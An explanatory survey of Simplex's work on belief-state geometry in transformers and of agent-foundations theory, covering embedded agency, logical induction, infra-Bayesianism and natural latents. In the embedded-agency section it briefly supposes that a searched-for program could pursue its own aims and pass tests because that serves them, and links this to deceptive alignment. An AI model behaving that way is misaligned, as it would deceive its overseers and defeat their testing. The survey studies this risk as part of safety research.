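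Now the observer sees a 0. S₀ contributes 1/3 to S₁, and S_R contributes half of 2/3, or 1/3, to S₀. Dividing each contribution by their sum gives the belief (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the second symbol had been another 1, only S_R could have emitted it, and the observer would know that the machine had moved to S₀.

Different beliefs can give the same forecast for the next symbol:

| Symbols seen | Belief (S₀, S₁, S_R) | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
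|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

A predictor that kept only its forecast for the next symbol would lose information it needs one step later. So, according to the theory, a network trained only to predict the next symbol should represent more than its forecast for that symbol.

With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle called the probability simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one state. The machine above has only seven reachable beliefs. Mess3, the process in the main experiment, also has three states, but any state can lead to any of its three symbols, so the observer never becomes certain. The belief update for each symbol maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Applying these three maps repeatedly, in every possible order, produces a fractal with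 infinitely many points.

### The 2024 experiment

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In this network the list had 64 numbers. The researchers ran the network on all possible input sequences, calculated the correct belief b for each, and looked for the linear map from the activations a that fitted best:

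b ≈ Wa + c.

The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal, although the network had seen nothing but symbols.

A flexible enough method might draw a fractal from any data, so the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map again. This time, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs still worked on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design alone.

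Their second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has 36 reachable beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. The researchers compared distances between pairs of activations with distances between the corresponding beliefs and got an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² was only 0.31 when they used next-symbol forecasts instead of beliefs. The network therefore represented distinctions between beliefs that its training objective did not directly require. The researchers found this information by combining all the layers, since no single layer contained it. The theory allows for this, because the last layer needs only the next forecast.

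The theory does not require the representation to be linear, and a later hand-built transformer solves the second task perfectly without a linear representation. The experiment also did not test whether the network used these beliefs to make its predictions.

More training does not necessarily bring a network closer to the correct beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the original experiment, and the match with the correct beliefs kept improving. In a single run of 100 million steps, however, the match later got worse and then began to level off. This may be because a finite network cannot compute the exact beliefs and instead learns a close approximation.

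### How attention changes the update

Bayes' rule works through a sequence one symbol at a time and feeds each belief into the next update. A transformer's attention layer processes all positions at once, so it cannot do this. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what happens to the update if the layer can only add up separate contributions from each symbol so far:

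r = π + Σₛ (P(state now | symbol at position s) − π),

where π is the belief before any symbols.

At each step, one version of Mess3 stays in its state with a probability of 90% or moves to each of the other two with a probability of 5%, then emits the new state's own symbol 85% of the time. After one A, the probability of state A rises from 1/3 to 0.85. After a second A, Bayes' rule gives about 0.97. The constrained sum instead starts from 1/3 and adds 0.52 for the latest A and 0.44 for the earlier one, whose contribution has been multiplied by 0.85, giving 1.29. This total still reflects the evidence, but it can't be a probability because it exceeds 1, so a later part of the network has to correct it.

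Piotrowski and colleagues used this equation to predict details of a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. If x is the chance of moving to each of the other states, attention to earlier symbols should fade by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, whatever the symbols are. For each symbol, attention should add a vector that points to one of the triangle's three corners. Both predictions matched the trained network closely. After attention, the activations formed a fractal like the one the constrained equation predicts, and only the next component, an MLP, turned it into the correct belief geometry. Simplex says the match is good but not perfect.

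This result partly answers the objection that computational mechanics describes only ideal predictors. The researchers predicted how a real network would differ from the ideal, though only for one architecture and one family of processes.

### Beliefs about separate parts

Ordinary text must have far more hidden states than these processes. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that for realistic data the belief simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so networks would have to compress it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) proposes how networks might do so.

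Suppose that the source consists of N parts with three states each. A belief about all the parts jointly needs 3^N − 1 dimensions, whereas a separate belief about each part needs 2N in total. With 20 parts, that is about 3.5 billion dimensions against 40. Separate beliefs lose nothing as long as each part evolves independently of the others once the observer has seen the symbol. (Natural latents, a concept from agent foundations, rest on a related kind of independence.)

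To test this, Shai and colleagues combined five processes, three of them versions of Mess3. They encoded each combination of the five outputs as one of 432 symbols, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. A joint belief about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each would vary in 10 in total. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations; a joint representation would have needed 135. The main network had only 120 dimensions, but one with 480 gave similar results. The network also represented beliefs about different processes in nearly perpendicular directions.

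The researchers then replaced a fraction of the symbols with random ones. An observer cannot tell which symbols are random, and the random ones carry no information about any of the parts. The correct beliefs about the parts therefore depend on one another, and tracking them separately becomes less accurate. Even so, at every noise level the networks' representations first shrank to about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With more noise, they later expanded to recover the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards separate beliefs, and think this plausibly extends to larger models.

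### What Simplex hopes to gain

Simplex describes its framework as a way of "theoretically predicting what internal structures transformers will learn, and why", from the training data. Interpretability researchers usually start with a trained network instead, search it for patterns and then try to interpret them. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It is designed on the assumption that each feature is a separate direction. If a network's activations form triangles and fractals, the tool may split these shapes into pieces, and researchers couldn't detect this without already knowing the correct structure.

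Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a method for reassembling such pieces on a small transformer trained on artificial data from five combined processes. Because the right answer was known, Levinson could measure how much the method missed before trying it on a real language model. It found all five processes without supervision, with an average R² of 0.61.

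Simplex also wants to explain how a model adapts to its prompt. Real training data come from many sources, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and computer code, so a predictor has to infer which source it is reading as well as that source's hidden state. With two sources, the combined belief is

η = (w₁η₁, w₂η₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of the sources and add up to 1. As the evidence for one source builds up, the other's part of the belief shrinks towards zero. Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, trained transformers on a mixture of two Mess3 processes and recovered this structure with an R² of about 0.985. An untrained network already reached 0.45, so a moderate R² means little without a control. The structure also emerged most cleanly when the initial weights were small.

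The theory also makes predictions about behaviour. Suppose a network has learned from 29 coins whose chances of heads run from 1/30 to 29/30 in equal steps, and is now given tosses of the fair one. Before the first toss it predicts heads with probability 1/2, which gives a loss of 1 bit. If the first toss is heads, coins biased towards heads become more likely and the prediction rises to about 0.66, so the expected loss rises to 1.07 bits. The loss returns to 1 bit only after many more tosses. Simplex found such a temporary rise in its experiments, and the rise was larger when training included more coins, so a model's behaviour on one task depends on what else it was trained on.

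### Looking for belief states in language models

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models of up to 8 billion parameters by putting sequences generated by 75 hidden Markov models in their prompts. The models' predictions generally approached the optimum as the sequences grew longer, but no single algorithm matched their behaviour in every setting. Of the three kinds of algorithm that remained plausible, two use only the last few symbols, as did a tiny transformer that the researchers trained. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough to show that a model updates a belief state. The researchers also found information in early layers that later layers bypassed, so being able to read a quantity out of a model does not show that the model uses it.

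Evidence from Balcells and colleagues, a group that includes Simplex's founders, is more favourable. They found that open language models reconstruct the belief geometry of a new source from the prompt and use it in their predictions, according to Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who repeated part of the experiment in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*.

But language models do not treat evidence as an ideal observer would. Someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses should assign a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. One head in two tosses and 20 in 40 both give 1/2. Another head should raise the first prediction to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51, so a belief state has to reflect the amount of evidence as well as the current estimate.

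Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They presented 64 coin tosses either as a list or as a count of heads and tails, then measured how far new tosses shifted the prediction to estimate how much weight the models gave the original 64. An ideal observer would give both forms the weight of 64 observations. The models gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 observations and the count the weight of 9 to 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, both forms had the weight of 58 to 67 observations. Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models store an answer but not how much evidence supports it, and recover that information by rereading the text. Being able to reread the prompt makes it less necessary for a model to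 store a complete belief, but an ideal predictor would still treat the two forms alike.

Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) addressed this by adding a known hidden state. While a language model wrote about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally switched to one of its two neighbours. A new transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on this text, tracked the correct belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could switch to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current direction, and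 a smaller part from learning how it changes. The first network's average activations for the eight directions also fitted a ring in the correct order better than in any of the 2,519 other possible orders.

Levinson, an independent researcher supported by Simplex, searched for belief geometry that no one had deliberately built into a model. He grouped features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and found 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape. Random groupings of the same features produced only three. If such a shape represents a belief, a point's position within it should predict the next word better than any single feature. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of examples, and two passed on both. None of the three random groups passed according to the reported values, although one did according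 to a caption.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because there were so few random groups. Even if real groups were no more likely to pass than random ones, all five passes would fall among the 13 real groups about 29% of the time. Levinson also tried to push the model's output towards particular corners of the shapes. Real groups scored between 0.12 and 0.42 on this test and random groups between 0.15 and 0.36, so it hardly separated them.

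The group with the highest steering score was the only one that did well on both tests. Its corners seemed to correspond to the third, first and second person. But its advantage disappeared for points inside the triangle, where a mixture of states should matter most, and text from the second-person corner was not recognisably in the second person. Levinson regards the results as preliminary and does not claim to have confirmed that the shapes are beliefs. Confirming this would require text for which researchers know the hidden variable.

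### Beliefs, decisions and goals

The theory of optimal prediction covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not later training such as reinforcement learning. Li, Zheng and colleagues studied these later stages using artificial data sources with two hidden variables, only one of which affects the reward. They tracked what happened to the network's belief about the variable that doesn't affect the reward.

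Much depends on whether developers penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a a probability proportional to

π_ref(a) · e^(q(a)/β),

where π_ref(a) is the pretrained model's probability for that answer and q(a) is its expected reward. If two answers earn the same reward and the pretrained model gave them probabilities of 30% and 10%, the first stays three times as likely as the second. Whatever beliefs lay behind that preference therefore continue to affect the model's choices. Most of the current training recipes that Li, Zheng and colleagues cite have no such penalty.

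In their small transformers, the unrewarded belief usually survived but did not always keep influencing the network's decisions. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the part of the belief that affects the next symbol was 98% as readable as before, but the belief's influence on decisions fell to 15% of its earlier level. Reinforcement learning with the penalty preserved that influence. Without the penalty, the small transformers eventually stopped using the belief, whereas language models exaggerated their existing preferences ten to twenty times. The researchers cannot explain this difference. Beliefs vanished only under prolonged weight decay, which shrinks unneeded weights, and only where neither the reward nor the next symbol depended on them.

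The structure that pretraining builds seems to survive reinforcement learning, which is good news for Simplex. But a researcher who finds an intact belief afterward cannot assume that the model acts on it. The experiments also covered only single decisions. An agent that takes many steps affects what it will see next, which may change what it needs to represent.

Another problem is that even a complete map of a model's beliefs would not reveal its goals. A burglar and a security guard may agree exactly on how likely a building is to be empty and still want different things. A theorem that capable agents must contain world models would not reveal those agents' goals either.

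The closest Simplex comes to a reply is its suggestion that different kinds of author, or personas, be treated as different sources, so that a prompt shifts the model's belief about which kind is writing. An author's aims could then be part of the hidden state, and researchers might be able to read them. But a model can represent a character's aims without having those aims itself. Once reinforcement learning has turned the model into an agent, its own choices also produce part of the text, and the theory does not yet explain what determines those choices. Shai and colleagues suggest that separate representations could show which behaviours developers can adjust independently, and give clues about how fine-tuning in one context affects behaviour in others.

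Simplex thinks the training data largely determine a network's representations and its behaviour on the training distribution, but that its behaviour elsewhere also depends on the architecture. It hopes to learn how different architectures generalise by combining its work on belief updating with its work on attention, and expects to have to go beyond both.

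## Agent foundations: what an agent, a goal and a concept are

Simplex looks for beliefs inside networks, while researchers in agent foundations ask what it means for a physical system to have beliefs, pursue a goal or use a concept. They want answers exact enough to prove theorems about. They have proved several, but only about idealised reasoners. Very little of the work has been applied to trained networks, and the institute that launched this research has since turned to policy.

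### The case for theory first

That institute is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that even extensive testing and a gut feeling that the system will keep working are not enough for an AI smarter than people. In one of their examples, an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator but instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution.

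Soares and Fallenstein argued that justified confidence in a system requires a precise statement of the problem it should solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but researchers could start on the statement at once. They compared this to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a position does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. Nobody can build the whole tree, but without the idea of one it is hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence. They accepted that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them, but thought this too dangerous where mistakes can kill people.

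*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presented many of the same problems as an intellectual puzzle. Demski and Garrabrant worried that developers would build powerful agents while still confused about what an agent is, but they did not expect an AI to cause a disaster by being "bad at counterfactuals". They compared their work to science rather than engineering.

They also gave a theoretical reason to distrust tests. Suppose a program should print only 1s, a single 0 is a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code. Before trusting a program of length L, a tester must see at least the largest number of 1s that any program of that length prints before its first 0. This number is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The best-known version counts the steps of simple Turing machines. Its value is 107 for machines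 with four states, 47,176,870 for five, and too large to write out in decimal digits for six.

The argument shows that a guarantee based on tests needs some assumption about which programs training is likely to produce. It doesn't show how long anyone would have to test a trained network, because such a network is not an arbitrary program.

### Agents inside their own world

The best-developed theory of an ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. It gives each program q that fits the history so far a weight of

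2^(−ℓ(q)),

where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it is a precise definition of good reasoning for an agent that stands outside its environment.

Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent Alexei and imagine him playing a video game. He sees a screen, presses buttons and can hold every possible game in his head. Their other agent, Emmy, lives inside the world she wants to change, as any real AI or person does. They call her situation embedded agency, and the theory fails in several ways for agents like her.

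Emmy's choice is a fact about her world. Alexei can imagine each button press and compare the results, but Emmy will take only one action, and it is unclear what "would" happen if she took another. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can lead to a bad decision. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0".

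1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half is true too.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, any statement with this property has a proof.

An agent that searches long enough therefore takes the $5. More experience will not correct the mistake, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees the result.

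Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of it. Bayesian learning has its strongest guarantees when one of the learner's hypotheses is true, an assumption called realizability. Without it, a learner can become very confident for no good reason. Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, heads or tails is typically ahead by about 100, which gives odds of around 400 million billion to one in favour of one false hypothesis over the other. As the tosses continue, the learner will swing forever between near-certainty in one and in the other.

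Finally, Emmy can reason about and change herself. If she builds a smarter successor, she can't check everything it will do, because if she could, it wouldn't be smarter. She would like to argue that her own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's is too because it reasons as she does. But Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on formal proof can't complete this argument. Emmy may also create agents by accident. If she searches a rich enough space for something that solves a problem, she may find a program that has its own aims and does well in her tests because that serves them. Deceptive alignment is the same worry applied to gradient descent.

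Theorists have begun to prove some of these failures, which they used to describe informally. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) does this for AIXI, focusing on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

### Logical induction

An agent that knows exactly which program it faces may still not know what the program will output, because it has not had time to compute the answer. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that fact, as it implies every other truth of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. ARC's heuristic arguments also concern this problem.

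*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for good reasoning under such uncertainty. In its imagined market, a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Every day, a separate process publishes more proofs, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices.

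Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The proof comes out on day 10. On day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and as far as the published proofs show, the shares could still be worthless. On day 10 it holds ten shares worth $10 that cost $5. By day 1,000 it is $500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing without limit, although it never risked more than $4.50.

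Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader like this one exploits the market. On any given day, its holdings have a range of possible values, given the proofs published by then. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken across all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if it can't be exploited by any trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time. This is a weaker version of the requirement in an old argument for probability theory, that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. A reasoner with limited time can't avoid every such set, but it can avoid those that a fast program could find.

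The main theorem is that a computer can meet this criterion for any process that publishes proofs. The algorithm adds more fast traders each day, so that every possible one is eventually included. It limits each trader's budget, combines their orders into those of a single large trader, and searches for prices at which this large trader would gain almost nothing, however the open statements turn out.

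Such prices exist only if the traders' orders change gradually as prices change. The statement "this statement's price is below 50 cents" shows why. It is true when its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no stable price. If its orders change gradually, there is a price near 50 cents at which it neither buys nor sells.

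Many properties follow from the criterion, usually because a reasoner without them would lose money to some trader. If the price of a statement moved between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so prices must converge, and their limits form a consistent set of probabilities. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high probabilities promptly, however long their proofs are. If no fast program can predict the digits of π better than chance, the reasoner learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. It also learns to trust its own future beliefs, which partly addresses Emmy's difficulty in trusting a successor.

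These guarantees concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable formula can predict how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of each provable statement, because such a formula could be used to decide which statements are provable. They called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also doesn't choose actions, so it doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem.

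### Infra-Bayesianism on a small decision

The main tool of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda for alignment is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, she described it as a framework for reinforcement learning when the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, which fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent judges each action by its lowest expected reward across the set and takes the action for which this is highest.

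Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on simple decisions. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The chance of a reward of 1 changes at every step in an unknown way, but it stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent chooses arm 2 because its worst-case chance is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1.

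A Bayesian agent must first decide how likely each value is. If it is sure that the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, it takes arm 1. If it considers all values in each range equally likely, it expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, so it takes arm 2, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. But if arm 1's range were 0.3 to 1, this Bayesian agent would expect 0.65 from arm 1 and switch to it, while the infra-Bayesian agent would stay with arm 2 because its guaranteed minimum, 0.4, is higher.

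The infra-Bayesian agent would stay even if arm 1 had paid out many times in a row. An adversary who controls the payments might be using those payouts to lure the agent, but if there is no adversary, the agent gives up money by staying. Whether the rule is sensible depends on how often an agent's environment is adversarial.

Another experiment measured this drawback. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. Regret here is how much less reward the agent gets than one that knows which world it is in.

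| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Infra-Bayesianism protected the agent from a badly wrong prior but gave no advantage when the prior was correct. Where nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 99 times the Bayesian agent's. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so in a typical run the infra-Bayesian agent chose that arm 99 times.

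The theory also covers environments that respond to an agent's policy, as other people and AI systems do. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box that contains $1. A predictor has already put $10 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only the closed box. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α dollars on average, while taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − α). Taking only the closed box is therefore better whenever α is above 0.55. Aryal and colleagues' agent chose correctly at every accuracy they tried, but they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to learn anything.

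Learning requires a new version of Bayes' rule. Each member of the agent's set has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and a plan with return f has the value λE_μ[f] + b under that member. When an observation rules out some futures, the agent removes them from μ but adds to b the value they contributed. For example, if λ is 1 and a ruled-out future had a probability of 50% and a return of 0.8, b rises by 0.4. Without this record, the agent might abandon a plan it had been right to make, because different members of the set may be worst before and after an observation.

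### The regret bounds Kosoy wants

A learning theorist would like to prove that an agent's regret grows more slowly than time, so that its average loss per step shrinks to zero. In infra-Bayesian theory, regret has a special meaning. Suppose that h is the true hypothesis and h(x) is the set of distributions it allows after action x. The best reward the agent could guarantee itself, if it knew h, is

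V* = max over x of the minimum over P in h(x) of E_P[reward],

and its regret after T steps is T · V* minus the reward it expects to collect. In the first example above, V* is 0.4. An agent that averages 0.4 has no regret, even if arm 1 was paying 0.7 all along. This modest standard is what makes guarantees possible when an adversary controls part of the world.

In her master's thesis, Kosoy analysed regret for an infra-Bayesian version of the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms. For a large class of these problems, she found a learner whose regret over T steps grows like √T. Up to a constant factor, that is about 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved bounds for a broader setting that includes simple forms of reinforcement learning. Neither work covers how much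 computation the learner would need, and a learner that needs too much would be unusable in practice.

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case in which a learner can achieve regret of about √T in polynomial time. Each arm is a point in a ball, each outcome is a point in another ball, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome of each arm must satisfy, and an adversary controls everything the equations leave open.

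The learner keeps a record of the outcomes it has seen, in the form of an ellipsoid. It scores each arm x by

the minimum over y of r(x, y) + λp(x, y),

where r is the reward for outcome y and p measures how far y lies outside the learner's experience. Unfamiliar bad outcomes therefore count for less, which makes the learner optimistic about arms it knows little about. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome is too surprising, then enlarges the ellipsoid and scores the arms again. This happens only about log T times. The total regret is roughly λ log T + T/λ, and setting λ to √T balances the two terms.

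Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that probably no fast algorithm exists. This happens if the outcomes lie in a simplex instead of a ball, or if the arms lie in a general polytope. In those cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. Bandit problems are among the simplest in learning theory, so these results suggest that moving to realistic environments will be difficult.

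Kosoy and Pathak proved most of the hardness results themselves, along with a bound of T^(2/3), or 10,000 after a million steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve the bound to √T. Soares and Fallenstein had chosen problems that they thought people could not safely delegate to an AI. A proof is safer to delegate than most work because people can check it, but checking it does not show whether the theorem was the right one to prove.

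The agenda is intended to produce an alignment method backed by a proof. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) describes one candidate, Physicalist Superimitation, as a hypothesised protocol for learning a user's values reliably and acting on them.

### Natural latents

To give an agent a goal, a developer also has to specify what the goal is about. Soares and Fallenstein used the example of an AI meant to produce as much diamond as possible. The developer can define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms, but the AI's model of the world may not contain atoms. It might be based on quantum physics, or on something nobody has discovered. They used the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding what a goal's terms correspond to in such a model.

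Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one mind's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another's. Their setting is two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ, which is something a model uses to explain them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)P(X₂ | Λ).
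- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine Λ. The remaining uncertainty about Λ, which information theorists write as H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), is zero in both cases.

Suppose a factory picks one of ten colours at random each morning, paints all of that day's bicycles that colour, and stamps each bicycle with its own random number. X₁ and X₂ are two bicycles made on the same day.

| Possible concept | Makes the bicycles independent? | Recoverable from either bicycle? |
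|---|---|---|
| The day's colour | yes | yes |
| The colour and the first bicycle's number | yes | no |
| Whether the colour is red | no | yes |

Only the colour meets both conditions. Adding the number would include information that can't be found on the second bicycle. Knowing only that the colour is not red leaves nine possible colours, and the bicycles will still match.

Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each explains them with a concept, modeled as a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that the person's concept is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whichever such latent the AI uses, exactly when the person's concept is a natural latent.

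The proof has two directions. If the person's concept is natural, each part of the world determines it, so the two parts share that information. The AI's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain the concept. For the converse, the AI could use X₁ itself as its latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ reveals nothing more about X₁. It could equally use X₂. A concept that is a function of every latent the AI might choose must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

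Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so it matters that the theorem still holds approximately when the conditions are only nearly met. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two majorities usually agree. They are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6% if every bias is equally likely. Knowing one batch therefore leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the majority in the other. The batches are independent given the bias, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

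The temperature of a gas is a more useful example. Anyone can estimate it accurately from any sizeable region, and once it is known, the detailed motions in distant regions are almost independent. If an AI predicted the gas as well as we do, and its latent made those regions independent, it would have to represent the temperature in some form.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can compute it. If an AI stored the temperature in a thoroughly scrambled form, the theorem would still hold, but researchers might never find the temperature. The theorem also requires the two minds to divide the world into the same parts, and many pairs of parts have no natural latent. Temperature is a much easier case than the concepts people care about most, such as human flourishing, which nobody has shown to meet the conditions even approximately.

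Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what the parts share, and a mind with limited capacity has reason to use it. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless the babies had already picked out most of the likely meanings. This is indirect evidence that minds tend to share concepts, but it doesn't show that those concepts are natural latents.

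### What the evidence consists of

Soares and Fallenstein would succeed by finding a definition that did for agents what Shannon's tree did for chess. Kosoy would succeed by proving that some practical training procedure produces an AI that acts on its user's values. Wentworth and Lorell would need a way to find the variable in a network that corresponds to a human concept, and a reason to expect that variable to keep its meaning as the network improves. None of them is close to succeeding.

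The evidence so far is mostly mathematical. Proofs show that logical inductors exist, that natural latents translate between agents' models, and that some infra-Bayesian learners have low regret. Several impossibility results, such as the NP-hardness proofs, rule out some approaches. The five-and-ten problem replaced a vague worry about self-knowledge with a specific error that any theory of choice has to avoid. These results are progress in mathematics and in stating the problem, but they provide little evidence about neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell's paper contains no experiments, and Aryal and colleagues' agents solve problems with two options, using hypotheses that people wrote by hand.

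The obvious objection is that none of this has changed how anyone trains a model. Developers still use gradient descent on large networks, and the theory has given them no loss function, dataset or test. The field has moved far from what its founders hoped for. In *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, MIRI wanted AI built from precisely specified decision algorithms, so that people could understand why it acts as it does, rather than an "impressive but poorly-understood code kludge", a description that fits large language models quite well.

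Demski and Garrabrant reply that they never meant the theory to be run as a program. They compare themselves to a computer scientist whose abstract model explains something that happens in real programs, even though no programmer would use the model itself. They concede that evolution produced human brains without any such theory, and one could now add that companies have produced very capable AI in much the same way. But their concern was whether anyone could be confident in such systems, and the capabilities of today's models do not settle that.

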